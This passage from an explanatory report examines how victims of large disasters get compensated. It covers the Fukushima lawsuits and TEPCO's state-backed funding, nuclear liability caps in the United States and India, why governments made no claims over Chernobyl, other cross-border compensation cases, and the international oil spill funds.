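The remaining option is to sue. *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (张, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, puts the total at dozens of suits with more than 12,000 plaintiffs. The awards have been modest. The first final judgment came in March 2022, when Japan's Supreme Court upheld awards of ¥1.4 billion to about 3,700 people, or some ¥380,000 each (Reuters, *Japan's top court orders damages for Fukushima victims in landmark decision*). In an Osaka case, 221 plaintiffs sought ¥2.9 billion in total, and in September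 2026 the court awarded about ¥90 million to 103 of them. The judges held TEPCO responsible regardless of negligence, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026).

In August 2026, 176 plaintiffs who had moved to Hokkaido settled with TEPCO for an undisclosed sum and an apology. Their leader, Seiichi Nakate, says in nuclear-news' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026) that they accepted because they could not "endure any more exhaustion". Other cases continue. Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reports that TEPCO was again ordered to pay compensation in October, and that more than 22,600 people were still living as evacuees in May 2026.

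The lawsuits mattered mainly because they helped to bring compensation to people who had never sued. In December 2022, after the judgments in the group suits had become final, the expert committee widened the guidelines on compensation for distress. TEPCO estimated that it owed about 1.48 million people a further ¥385 billion, and by March 2026 it had paid ¥348 billion to 1.37 million of them. That is hundreds of times the ¥1.4 billion that one case won for its 3,700 plaintiffs. About 60,000 people have still not received a claim form, mostly because TEPCO doesn't know where they live.

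The plaintiffs' claims against the government, which many of them blame for lax supervision, have failed. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2022 that the state was not liable, and lower courts have followed that ruling. The Osaka judges found a substantial possibility that the accident would have happened even if regulators had intervened.

### Fukushima: where the money came from

By the end of March 2026 TEPCO had paid ¥11.68 trillion, or more than $70 billion. Of this, ¥7.94 trillion went to evacuees, businesses and other victims, and ¥3.74 trillion went to governments for decontamination and for storing the contaminated soil. These figures come from Japan's Board of Audit, as summarised by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026).

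TEPCO could not have found that much by itself. Its net assets before the accident were about ¥2.5 trillion. Nor did its compulsory cover go far. Private insurers in Japan exclude earthquakes and tsunamis, so operators buy a separate indemnity contract from the state for those risks. TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026) gives the amount received under that contract as ¥188.9 billion. State-backed grants had reached ¥11,557.2 billion by 24 August 2026. The share is

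188.9 ÷ (188.9 + 11,557.2) = 1.6 per cent.

The ¥188.9 billion was also state money, although people often call it insurance and TEPCO had paid for the contract. The grants have continued, with more in September, October and November.

The grants come through a body the government set up in September 2011, now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation (NDF). The government gives the NDF up to ¥15.4 trillion in special bonds, which it can exchange for cash on demand. Whenever TEPCO expects its payouts to exceed the money it has received, it applies for more, and the NDF cashes some bonds and passes the money on. The August application was the 172nd. Because the money is a grant and not a loan, TEPCO doesn't record it as debt, which has kept the company solvent.

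The government borrows the money from banks for a year at a time and recovers the principal from the NDF. All Japan's nuclear operators together pay the NDF ¥194.6 billion a year, including ¥67.5 billion from TEPCO. TEPCO also pays a special contribution that depends on its profits. The contribution was zero for 2022, ¥230 billion for 2023 and ¥40 billion for 2025. The state gives the NDF some money for soil storage. The NDF also owns a controlling stake in TEPCO. The plan is to sell the shares for ¥4 trillion, but the NDF hasn't sold any yet.

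Companies that had no accident themselves are paying about ¥127 billion a year towards the cost of TEPCO's accident. The arrangement resembles the American retrospective premium, except that the Japanese parliament created it after the accident, too late for the other operators to take it into account.

By March 2026 the government had recovered ¥3.58 trillion. The Board of Audit calculated when the government would recover the full ¥15.4 trillion under different assumptions.

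| Assumption | Share sales | Recovery complete | TEPCO's total contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits and share price reach their targets | ¥4.0 trillion | 2050 | ¥5.1 trillion |
| Only the share price reaches its target | ¥4.0 trillion | 2054 | ¥4.5 trillion |
| Only profits reach their target | ¥1.0 trillion | 2059 | ¥6.6 trillion |
| Neither improves on 2025 | ¥1.0 trillion | 2065 | ¥5.6 trillion |

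Even if everything goes to plan, TEPCO's own contributions repay only a third of the money. The plan requires the share price to average ¥1,500, but it averaged ¥615 in the 2025 financial year. Jiji Press' *TEPCO Swings into Annual Net Loss* (2026) reports that TEPCO also lost ¥454.2 billion that year, after more than ¥900 billion of charges for dismantling the plant. If TEPCO keeps making small special contributions, as in the second row of the table, recovery takes four years longer but TEPCO pays less in total, because the other operators go on contributing. The Board asked the NDF to explain its reasons when it doesn't demand a special contribution.

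None of these dates allows for interest, which taxpayers cover. Interest was negligible while Japanese rates were at zero. At the March 2026 average rate of 1.287 per cent, it would be about ¥102 billion a year, twice the total interest the government had paid over the previous fifteen years.

TEPCO's estimate of total compensation rose from ¥12.3 trillion in 2021 to ¥13.8 trillion in March 2026, and the Board expects more increases. Since August 2023 TEPCO has also been releasing treated water from the plant into the sea, and some countries have responded by restricting imports of Japanese seafood. By March 2026 TEPCO had paid over ¥90 billion on about 1,100 claims for the resulting losses.

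### Is a cap a subsidy?

Critics of Price-Anderson regard the cap as a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of the worst accidents and lowers its insurance costs. Supporters reply that the cap is part of a bargain in which operators accept compulsory insurance and responsibility for each other's accidents, and victims get an assured source of money, probably faster than through ordinary lawsuits.

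Insurers won't cover an unlimited sum, which is part of the supporters' case for capping liability. But this justifies limiting the insurance, not the liability. Japan, Germany and Switzerland require operators to carry a fixed amount of cover and leave their liability unlimited.

The benefit of removing the cap is less clear, since an operator can't pay more than it has. The American Nuclear Society points out that a right to sue is not a right to collect. Fukushima offers some support to both sides of the argument over caps. TEPCO's liability was legally unlimited, but it needed an enormous amount of public money to compensate victims. However, if Japanese law had capped TEPCO's liability at its ¥188.9 billion of cover, the company would have had no legal duty to pay the rest, and the state would have had a weaker case for making it contribute more than ¥5 trillion over the coming decades.

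The other argument for a cap is that nobody would build reactors without one. The industry has said so since the 1950s, and its trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute (2021), writing for its members, warned that contractors would be much less likely to work for the government without protection. The Department of Energy (2023) agreed that there was no adequate alternative. The evidence for this argument is mostly statements from companies that benefit from the protection. The authority to cover new power reactors lapsed for several months from August 2002 and again from the end of 2003 to August 2005, but these lapses are a poor test because no American company was about to start building one.

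Some evidence suggests that investors do worry about liability. In 2026 Japan agreed to help finance a $40 billion project to build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama. Talks had stalled because Japanese lenders feared that they might be liable for a meltdown, according to a Financial Times report reposted as nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026). American officials had assured them that they would not be, but not in writing. Lenders are not operators, and Price-Anderson would in any case cover others found liable, up to its limit. The lenders' hesitation suggests that even a remote chance of liability can hold up a project.

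The size of any subsidy depends on how likely a very large accident is. If a single reactor caused $90 billion of damage, about what CRS gives for Fukushima, roughly $74 billion would lie above the American limit. If the chance of such an accident were 1 in 100,000 per reactor each year, the expected uncovered loss would be about $740,000 per reactor a year, somewhat less than the average premium of $1.1 million for a site with one reactor. At 1 in 10,000, it would be $7.4 million. Both probabilities are illustrations, and the true figure is hard to establish because there have been so few accidents. The cap is also worth less than these amounts to an operator that could not have paid $74 billion anyway.

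If one accident damaged three reactors at a single American site, as at Fukushima, CRS puts the liability limit at $47.8 billion, about half of the damage in Japan. That total counts the site's $500 million of insurance once and a full round of retrospective premiums for each of the three reactors.

### India's new caps

India recently rewrote its liability law to attract investment. Its 2010 law capped the operator's liability but also let the operator recover money from a supplier whose faulty equipment had caused the accident. This was unusual, since nuclear laws generally allow such recovery only if the contract provides for it or the supplier meant to cause harm. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* calls this right to recover from suppliers a key reason foreign reactor companies were reluctant to enter the country.

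India's new SHANTI Act received presidential assent on 20 December 2025. It ends the state's monopoly on nuclear power and removes the operator's automatic claim against suppliers of defective equipment. An operator can still include a right of recovery in its contracts, so The Federal's *SHANTI Bill 2025 opens India's nuclear sector to private participation* goes too far in concluding that suppliers will have no liability at all.

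News coverage has also tended to present the cap as doubled, from ₹15 billion to ₹30 billion. That holds only for reactors that produce more than 3,600 megawatts of heat, and India has none in operation. The limits in Mondaq's *Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill 2025* fall with size:

| Thermal power of the reactor | Operator's cap |
|---|---|
| Above 3,600 MW | ₹30 billion (about $340 million) |
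| 1,500 to 3,600 MW | ₹15 billion |
| 750 to 1,500 MW | ₹7.5 billion |
| 150 to 750 MW | ₹3 billion |
| Up to 150 MW | ₹1 billion |

The 2010 law applied the ₹15 billion limit to every power reactor, so the new law lowers the operator's cap for smaller ones. The government covers the difference up to 300 million Special Drawing Rights, about $410 million, in line with the Supplementary Compensation treaty. Critics point out that Union Carbide paid more than this, $470 million, for the 1984 gas leak at its Bhopal pesticide plant.

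A group of professors, scientists and others has challenged the Act in India's Supreme Court. The Pioneer's *Nuclear liability cap* (2026) reports that at a hearing in August 2026 their lawyer, Prashant Bhushan, likened the cap to letting operators cut corners on safety. Chief Justice Surya Kant replied that a cap on the operator does not stop a court from awarding fair compensation, and the judges asked the government whether it agreed. If the government agrees, victims could win more than the Act provides, and somebody other than the operator would have to pay the rest.

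## Harm across borders: why governments rarely claim

People harmed by a reactor in their own country can claim against its operator. The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, contaminated farms across much of Europe, but people outside the Soviet Union had no operator they could realistically pursue. Several governments considered seeking payment from the Soviet Union, but none presented a state claim, and they compensated their own farmers instead.

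### Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, during a test of whether a slowing turbine could still power the plant's equipment in a blackout. The operators had switched off the emergency cooling and blocked warning signals so that the test could go on. Moscow did not alert its neighbours. Malone, in *The Chernobyl Accident*, describes how the news got out two days later, when a worker set off a radiation alarm at a Swedish nuclear plant.

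The radioactive cloud from Chernobyl reached West Germany on 29 April 1986. That November, the federal government told parliament that radiation at ground level had doubled in the north and risen as much as tenfold in the south (Bundesregierung 1986). It expected no detectable illness, and estimated that the average person's extra dose over a lifetime would be at most about equal to a year of natural background radiation.

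The losses abroad were therefore mostly commercial. Governments stopped sales of milk from cows that had eaten fresh grass, and farmers destroyed vegetables. Italian farmers said in May that they were losing $3.3 million a day. Other losses came from trade bans, such as the European Community's ban on fresh food from Eastern Europe, which cost Poland about $1 million that month.

Demands for money followed almost at once, and many were small. Malone's list includes an Italian farmer who sued the Soviet Union for $730 in an Italian court, a Belgian who planned to sue for $1,500, and the state of Oregon, which said it would bill Moscow $73,000 for testing air, water and vegetables. The European Parliament called on the Soviet Union to compensate Western European farmers, and the West German government demanded compensation for its own farmers. Swedish officials looked into suing but thought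 they probably couldn't.

Britain kept the possibility of a claim open for years. On 1 July 1986 a Foreign Office minister said the government was studying one, according to Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament. On 10 July the government formally reserved its right to claim. Later that month a minister explained that a formal claim, "should we decide to make one", would wait until the full extent of the damage was known (Hansard, 1986). The agriculture minister, Michael Jopling, raised the farmers' losses with a visiting Soviet official. But Jopling, who chaired the European Community's agriculture ministers at the time, had no plans to coordinate claims for the Community's farmers (Hansard, 1986).

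When an MP asked in October 1989 what compensation Britain had sought for Chernobyl, the minister replied only that the position remained as stated in July 1986 (Hansard, 1989). In April 1991 the prime minister, John Major, told Parliament that the Soviet Union had paid Britain nothing and was not a party to the nuclear liability conventions, according to the John Major Archive's *PMQT Written Answers* (1991). The Soviet Union dissolved eight months later. Restrictions on some British sheep farms lasted until 2012, so waiting to learn the full extent of the damage before claiming would have taken 26 years.

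West Germany gave up sooner and explained its decision better. The federal government reported in November that several international bodies were examining whether claims existed and how they could be enforced. But the Soviet Union refused to recognise such claims, and West Germany could not bring a case before any international tribunal on its own. It therefore focused on improving the liability treaties for future accidents.

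By then West Germany had already paid most of its farmers. Its law entitled people harmed by a foreign reactor to compensation from their own government if they could not recover from the foreign operator, up to 1 billion Deutschmarks in total. Only Switzerland had a similar law. The West German government's *Haftungsproblematik bei Reaktorunfällen* (1986), a reply to a question from the Greens, gives 30,392 applications and DM 38.7 million paid by mid-June, seven weeks after the explosion. By October the total had reached DM 209 million, and the government had paid another DM 71 million to vegetable growers whose losses the law did not cover. It had also set aside DM 125 million for its share of other cases. The DM 280 million already paid was worth about $140 million, roughly thirty times what Canada had claimed for Cosmos 954.

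Britain had no such law and improvised. One MP pointed out that farmers whose lambs had missed the market could not wait for a case at the International Court of Justice (Hansard). By December 1986, Britain had three compensation schemes for sheep producers, which Jopling called "fair and balanced" (Hansard). Welsh farmers alone had received more than £8.9 million by 1998 (Brady, 1998, *Chernobyl compensation for Welsh farmers nears £9m*).

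After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Chernobyl plant belonged to Ukraine, which was itself one of the countries worst affected by the accident. Western governments, including some that had once talked of seeking compensation from Moscow, paid for most of the €1.5 billion steel arch that now covers the wrecked reactor.

### The five steps of a state claim

A state claim has to get through five steps before anyone sees any money.

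The government must choose to claim, and nobody can force it to. Britain seems to have chosen not to claim for the vehicle damaged in the Turks and Caicos Islands, although it had a good legal case.

**A claim needs a rule that binds the other state.** No liability treaty bound the Soviet Union after Chernobyl, so any claim would have had to rest on general international law. Lawyers disagreed about what that law required. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say*, published soon after the accident, Phillip Trimble of UCLA said that states had been held responsible for cross-border pollution only under specific treaties. Edith Brown Weiss of Georgetown University replied that a state at least had to give others timely warning, which Moscow had not done.

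A year later, Malone thought the Soviet Union was certainly responsible. Malone set out three possible grounds: strict liability for very dangerous activities on a state's territory, liability only for failing to take reasonable care, and liability for pollution beyond what neighbours can reasonably be expected to tolerate. Malone considered strict liability the weakest, but that may not have mattered much here, because the Soviet authorities had themselves blamed the operators for breaking safety rules.

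China and South Korea, with 73 reactors between them, had still not joined any of the nuclear liability treaties when Miyazaki (2021) surveyed the membership in *Nuclear Compensation*.

**The claimant must prove cause and loss.** The case of the metal ring that landed on a Kenyan village in 2024 has stalled at this step because the ring's origin remains in doubt. Argentina knew the source of the alleged harm when it took Uruguay to the International Court of Justice over a pulp mill on their shared river. In 2010 the court ruled that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly, but it found no conclusive evidence of harm to the river and awarded no money.

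Illness that appears years after an accident is the hardest loss to prove. The German government told the Greens that contaminated goods and acute injuries were usually easy to prove, but that a later cancer might have other causes and no method existed for tracing it to the accident. It refused to make defendants disprove the link because, it said, liability would then have no limit.

Malone notes that international law did not ordinarily compensate purely economic loss, and much of the farmers' loss came from precautions that their own governments had ordered. West German authorities and other governments had recommended different contamination limits, so Moscow could have asked why food that was too dangerous to sell in one place was acceptable in another, much as it had told Canada that the search for Cosmos 954 was unnecessary.

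**A court or tribunal must have the power to decide the claim.** The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have agreed to its jurisdiction, and the Soviet Union had not. The United States could not easily complain, because it had withdrawn its own general consent in October 1985 after the court agreed to hear Nicaragua's case against it. Even a state that has consented may have excluded disputes involving national security, and a defendant can rely on the claimant's exclusions as well as its own.

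Australia and New Zealand took France to court in 1973 over fallout from its nuclear tests in the Pacific. The court ordered interim measures. In 1974, after France said it would stop testing in the atmosphere, the judges ruled that there was nothing left to decide, so they never ruled on damage.

Private claimants can sue in a national court instead, though foreign governments are generally immune there. American sailors who had joined the relief effort off Fukushima sued TEPCO and General Electric, a supplier of the plant's reactors, in US courts. Japanese claimants also sued General Electric there, and both cases failed. According to Miyazaki's volume, the nuclear treaties would normally have barred such suits from the start, so the claimants had a chance only because the treaties did not apply.

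A government that wins an award may still struggle to collect it. In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn them, and in 1949 it awarded Britain about £844,000. Albania did not pay. The dispute was settled only in the 1990s, when Albania agreed to pay $2 million and Britain agreed to stop blocking the release of Albanian gold. The UN Security Council can in principle enforce the court's judgments, but five nuclear powers have vetoes there and can block enforcement against themselves.

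### Why the governments held back

The difficulty of these steps explains why a claim over Chernobyl would probably have failed, but not why no government presented one. A government can present a claim through its embassy without going to court. Canada claimed compensation from the Soviet Union in 1979 without any tribunal that could bind Moscow, and received C$3 million.

The explanation with the clearest official backing is that there was no court to hear a claim and the Soviet Union refused to recognise any. The West German government gave both reasons. They justify expecting little money more than they justify not asking for it. Still, if West Germany had asked and been refused, it would have had no further way to pursue the claim.

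Major's 1991 answer also gives some official support to the view that governments rarely claim because the law is doubtful, but it was slightly misleading. Britain belonged to the Paris Convention, the Soviet Union would most naturally have joined the Vienna Convention, and the protocol linking the two did not take effect until 1992. Soviet membership would therefore not have helped a Welsh sheep farmer. The Soviet Union had indeed joined neither convention, but that cannot have been the whole reason Britain had received nothing.

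The best-known explanation is that governments feared setting a precedent that others could use against their own industries. There is direct evidence of this for Britain. Malone cites a June 1986 news agency report in which the agriculture minister said the government was considering a claim but was hesitant, because Scandinavian countries might then claim for acid rain. British power stations were sending a good deal of sulphur towards Scandinavia.

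Fear of setting a precedent probably influenced Britain, and perhaps other countries with reactors, but it can't explain why governments across Europe didn't claim. Norway had no nuclear power stations and suffered from acid rain, so a precedent for cross-border pollution claims would have suited it. Austria had built a nuclear power station but never switched it on, because voters rejected it in 1978. Neither country claimed, although both had serious fallout from Chernobyl.

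Weak proof of causation does little to explain why governments did not claim against Moscow after Chernobyl. It would have defeated claims for cancer, but West Germany had paid DM 209 million under a law that required the accident to be an adequate cause of each loss, so its officials had already accepted the causal link thousands of times. The law was still unsettled on whether Moscow had to pay for other governments' precautions.

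Britain's losses may have been too small to justify a dispute with a superpower. The Welsh payments averaged about £740,000 a year. West Germany's losses were far larger than those for which Canada had claimed, but they were still only about a thousandth of the federal budget.

The remaining explanation is diplomacy, which many people would put first. The British and West German governments did not give it as a reason in any of their answers, so it has to be inferred from the timing. In August 1986 Soviet experts gave a detailed account of the Chernobyl accident to specialists from 62 countries in Vienna. In September, at a conference that the West German chancellor had initiated, governments agreed on two treaties, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on emergency help. In October the American and Soviet leaders met at Reykjavik to discuss nuclear weapons. A large compensation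 claim would have been awkward at any time during these months. Ministers rarely tell parliament that they are dropping a claim to please the other side, so the lack of any mention in the official record proves little either way.

Domestic compensation probably mattered as well, though this too is inference. Once farmers had been paid, they had less reason to press for a claim, and the only party still owed money was the treasury, which could drop the matter quietly. West Germany's law, the most generous in Europe, may have made an international claim less likely in this way.

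### Cases that produced money or a judgment

Some governments and victims have won compensation, or at least a judgment, for cross-border harm. Five cases outside the space and nuclear treaties show how differently this can happen.

| Case | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trail smelter, Canada to the United States, 1930s | Both governments, then a tribunal that they created | $428,000 paid |
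| Bikini nuclear test, United States to Japan, 1954 | The two governments | $2 million paid |
| Sandoz fire, Switzerland to countries on the Rhine, 1986 | The company, in negotiation | Roughly 40 million Swiss francs paid |
| Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, 1990–91 | A UN commission | $52.4 billion paid |
| Missouri's COVID-19 suit against China, 2020 | An American court, without China taking part | Judgment for about $24.5 billion; nothing collected by late 2025 |

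The Trail smelter, in British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide over the border and damaged forests and farms in Washington State. In 1935 the two governments signed a treaty under which Canada paid $350,000 for past damage and a tribunal would decide the rest. The tribunal awarded another $78,000 in 1938 and ordered controls on the smelter in 1941, but refused to award anything for the violation of American sovereignty. It ruled that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another, if there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. This ruling became the standard authority for cross-border pollution claims, although Canada had agreed in advance to let the tribunal decide the case.

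In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat, the *Fukuryu Maru*, with radioactive ash. All 23 of the crew fell ill and one died that September. Japan's tuna trade collapsed for a time. In January 1955 the United States paid $2 million ex gratia, probably because this was a small sum for placating an angry ally that it badly wanted to keep. Malone concludes that the payment reflected a belief that the law required it, but this is hard to accept, since the American government had taken care to avoid saying so.

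On 1 November 1986, six months after Chernobyl, a chemical warehouse near Basel caught fire. Water used to fight the fire washed tonnes of pesticides into the Rhine and killed eels and other fish for hundreds of kilometres downstream, harming some of the same countries that Chernobyl had affected. Swiss authorities were slow to warn their neighbours, which might have supported a claim against Switzerland, but the downstream governments did not pursue one. They and other claimants dealt with the warehouse's owner, Sandoz, which was solvent, did business in their countries and could be sued in ordinary courts. None of this was true of the Soviet ministry that ran Chernobyl.

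After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council forced it to pay for the direct losses caused by its invasion of Kuwait. The Council declared Iraq liable and set up the UN Compensation Commission, funded by a share of Iraq's oil export revenue, at first 30 per cent. The commission dealt with about 2.7 million claims and awarded $52.4 billion, including about $5 billion for environmental harm such as the smoke and oil from Kuwait's burning wells. The last payment came in January 2022. Claimants never had to find Iraqi assets, because the Council controlled the oil income before Iraq could spend it. An industrial accident is unlikely to put the responsible state's income under that kind of outside control.

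Missouri won a judgment against China but had no such control over the money. It sued in April 2020, alleging that Beijing had hidden the Covid-19 outbreak and hoarded protective equipment. American law makes foreign states immune from most suits, so an appeal court allowed only the hoarding claim, which concerned commercial activity. China never took part, and in March 2025 the judge accepted Missouri's estimate of its losses, tripled it under competition law and entered judgment by default. To collect, Missouri must find Chinese state property in the United States that is used for business and not protected by any other immunity. In late 2025 it was still asking the State Department to deliver formal notice of the judgment to Beijing.

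In the four paid cases and in Cosmos 954, either the payer had agreed to pay or someone else controlled its money. Missouri had neither an agreement nor control of the money, and Britain had neither for four decades after the Corfu judgment. The parties that agreed also gained something. The Trail smelter could stay open, the United States went on testing bombs, and Sandoz settled its dispute with the countries where it sold its products. These are only a few famous cases, and they would not include a successful claim that stayed private. But they suggest that a good legal argument helps most when the other side already has a reason to settle.

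### The case for settling

Governments have reasons to accept ex gratia payments, which lawyers who want clear rules tend to regard as failures. Japan received its money ten months after the Bikini test, whereas the Trail dispute lasted from the 1920s to 1941 and the last claimants against Iraq waited more than thirty years. Suttenberg (2016) imagines a French reactor contaminating Germany's Black Forest and thinks that a German claim against France ought to succeed, but only after years of litigation. Germany would have to clean up the forest in the meantime and might still lose the case.

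A settlement also lets two governments maintain the rest of their relationship. The American lawyers Myres McDougal and Norbert Schlei, whom Malone quotes, praised the Bikini payment because it compensated Japan without a Japanese demand to end the tests, which the United States considered vital to the defence of both countries. Malone objects that weighing interests this way nearly always favours the polluter, because lost income and military advantage are much easier to measure than clean air. The objection is a strong one, but if Japan had insisted on a ruling, it would probably have received neither the ruling nor the $2 million.

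A government that drops a claim can get something in return. The early-warning treaty agreed in Vienna in September 1986 came into force on 27 October, six months after the Chernobyl explosion, and dealt directly with the Soviet silence that had made the fallout more dangerous. The Soviet Union might have accepted the treaty even if it had faced a claim for several hundred million Deutschmarks, but the negotiations would surely have been harder.

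Governments usually settle claims without the people who lose most from the settlement. Japan accepted the $2 million as full settlement of all claims over the 1954 tests. Hundreds of other Japanese boats had been fishing in the region, and some crew members later blamed fallout for their cancers. By then they could no longer seek compensation from the United States. In 2016 a group of former fishermen and relatives sued their own government for failing to disclose records of the crews' exposure, and lost.

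## Oil spills: a fund that pays thousands of claims

The *Princess Empress*, a small tanker carrying 800,000 litres of fuel oil, sank off Mindoro in the Philippines on 28 February 2023 after its engine failed. By the end of 2025 the ship's insurer and an international fund had paid 36,873 claims, most of them from people who fish for a living. The nuclear and space treaties have not led to a comparable number of paid claims.

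The oil regime has done much worse after very large spills. In 2026 the fund declined to pay after a tanker ran aground off Oman. The United States never joined the regime, and two oil companies paid far more under American law than the treaties allow for any spill.

### Three layers of money

The 1992 Civil Liability Convention makes the shipowner strictly liable up to a cap that rises with the ship's size. An owner whose ship carries more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have insurance up to that cap, and member states are supposed to check that tankers using their ports have it. Most tanker owners buy this insurance from P&I (protection and indemnity) clubs, mutual insurers that shipowners own.

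The 1992 Fund, the main oil spill fund, pays when the damage exceeds the cap on the shipowner's liability. It also pays when the owner and insurer can't or won't, and in some cases where the treaty exempts them. Countries that want more protection can join the Supplementary Fund.

| Layer | Who finances it | Total available per spill, including the layers above it in this table |
|---|---|---|
| Shipowner's liability | The owner's insurer | SDR 4.51 million to 89.77 million, by tonnage |
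| 1992 Fund | Oil receivers in 123 member states | SDR 203 million (about $271 million) |
| Supplementary Fund | Oil receivers in 34 of those states | SDR 750 million (about $1 billion) |

Suppose a tanker of 100,000 tons, whose owner's liability is capped at about SDR 64.5 million, does SDR 1 billion of damage. The insurer pays 64.5 million and the 1992 Fund adds 138.5 million. In a country that also belongs to the Supplementary Fund, that fund adds 547 million, and victims recover 75 per cent of their losses. In a country that belongs only to the 1992 Fund, they recover about 20 per cent.

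More than 430 companies that import oil by sea finance the 1992 Fund. According to IOPC Funds, 1.43 billion tonnes of oil counted towards contributions in 2024. India received 17 per cent of it, and Japan and South Korea about 10 per cent each. The levy agreed in November 2025 was £34.5 million, or about 2.4 pence per tonne. Companies in the Philippines received half of 1 per cent of the oil, so they would pay under £200,000 of such a levy, while the Fund has paid about $41 million for the *Princess Empress* spill alone. The Fund also covers 38 member states that received no such oil and paid nothing.

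Many owners of small tankers have accepted more liability than the treaty requires. Under a voluntary agreement called STOPIA, they and their insurers reimburse the 1992 Fund so that they bear up to SDR 20 million of the cost of a spill. Shipowners offered this in 2006, when governments were considering a revision of the treaty limits. Comité Maritime International's *The IOPC Funds*, a report for maritime lawyers on the Funds' November 2025 meetings, puts the number of ships in the agreement at 7,814. If a review due in 2026 finds that either shipowners or oil receivers have borne more than 60 per cent of the cost of claims, the two sides are to restore the balance.

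### One claim, from filing to payment

A fisher on Mindoro who lost income because of the *Princess Empress* spill files a claim at a local claims office. The 1992 Fund and the ship's insurer, the Shipowners' P&I Club, run the office together, so the fisher files only once and doesn't need to know which of them will pay. They accept claims for clean-up, damaged property, lost earnings in fishing and tourism, and the cost of restoring the environment. Lost earnings matter most to small claimants, but international law does not ordinarily compensate this kind of loss, which was one of the problems with a claim over Chernobyl.

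The fisher must then show how much money the spill cost. The rules ask for accounts "or other appropriate evidence", but people who sell their catch on the beach seldom keep accounts. According to The Manila Times' *Insurers pay P2.54B Princess Empress claims* (2024), missing documents slowed work on the claims until local fisheries experts finished a study in March 2024. A study like this lets assessors estimate what a typical boat would have earned and apply the figure to everyone in a similar position. By November 2024, 26,034 fishers had received 823 million pesos, or about $540 each, an amount few lawyers would sue a foreign insurer to recover.

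If the fisher accepts the offer, the payment settles the claim. If not, the fisher has to sue within three years of the damage and no later than six years after the accident. Suing preserves the right to compensation but doesn't guarantee any money, as IOPC Funds (2025) reminded claimants before the *Princess Empress* deadline of 28 February 2026. Those claimants could still settle after suing.

By the end of 2025, the claims office had registered 40,842 claims, made a payment on about 90 per cent of them and refused 9 per cent. The International Spill Control Organization's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings* lists 34,063 paid claims at the November session, so the office was still making payments quickly almost three years after the spill.

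Claimants often got less than they asked for. They had claimed 4.0 billion pesos, and the 1992 Fund had paid 2.4 billion, not counting the insurer's share. Tourism businesses did especially badly. By September 2025 assessors had approved 997 of their 2,891 claims, for an average of about 3,500 pesos ($60). Clean-up had cost about $29 million by then, compared with $17 million for fishers and fish traders.

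In July 2024 another small tanker, the *Terranova*, sank in Manila Bay during a typhoon. Salvors recovered 97 per cent of its cargo, but claims staff touring the coastal towns had still collected 41,516 claims by the end of 2025. Fishers were due to get their first payments in early 2026, about eighteen months after the spill. A lawsuit would probably have taken longer, but eighteen months is a long wait for a family that lives on the daily catch.

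### The record since 1978

The Funds had dealt with 159 incidents and paid £778 million by early 2025, according to Interspill's *IOPC Funds*, a trade-show listing. By the end of that year they had paid £823 million, or roughly £5 million per incident. About £331 million of that came from an earlier fund set up under the 1971 treaty.

Several large countries remain outside the 1992 Fund, including the United States, Brazil, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. China's membership covers only Hong Kong. The Supplementary Fund has existed since 2005 but had not had to pay for any spill as of February 2026, according to IOPC Funds.

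Most claims are resolved without a court judgment. The sinking of the *Solar 1* in the Philippines in 2006 led to 32,466 claims, of which the insurer and the Fund have paid 26,872. By August 2025 the only disputes left were two lawsuits, one by 967 fishers who had offered no evidence and one by a group of municipal employees. After oil from an unknown ship reached Israel in 2021, the Fund settled 387 of 415 claims, though it paid only 10.5 million of the 34.8 million shekels claimed.

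The worst exception is the *Redfferm*, a barge that sank at Lagos, Nigeria, in 2009 and spilled between 100 and 650 tonnes of oil. The Fund rejected all the claims, partly because the barge was certified only for inland waters and so was not a "ship" under the treaty. In 2022 a Nigerian judge awarded 102 communities more than $92 million against the owners and charterers of the barge and of the tanker that had loaded it. The Fund, which was also a defendant, is still fighting the case and has paid nothing.

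### The *Prestige*: when losses exceed the limit

In November 2002 the tanker *Prestige* broke in two off north-western Spain and spilled about 63,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, which reached the coasts of Spain, France and Portugal. The Supplementary Fund did not yet exist and the 1992 Fund's limit was lower than it is now, so €171.5 million was available for compensation. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Prestige payments limited* puts the share of the shipowner's insurer, the London P&I Club, at around €25 million.

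When valid claims exceed the limit, the treaty requires the Fund to pay every claimant the same proportion. The Fund therefore has to estimate the total before it pays anyone, because paying early claimants in full might leave too little for later ones. In 2003 it set payments at 15 per cent of each loss, a decision France's environment minister called premature. A fisher with an approved loss of €10,000 received €1,500, and could expect another €1,500 after the Fund raised the proportion to 30 per cent in 2006.

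Governments can make up the difference. Spain compensated many of its fishers and then claimed from the Fund in their place. After the *Erika* spill off Brittany in 1999, the French state and the oil company Total, which had also paid for clean-up, agreed to be paid last. This eventually allowed the Fund to pay the other claimants' approved losses in full.

Spain also sued the American Bureau of Shipping, which had certified the *Prestige* as seaworthy, but lost in the American courts. The Fund separately sued the Bureau in France to recover money it had paid out. In February 2025, more than twelve years later, a court in Bordeaux ruled that the Fund had sued too late. The Fund has appealed.

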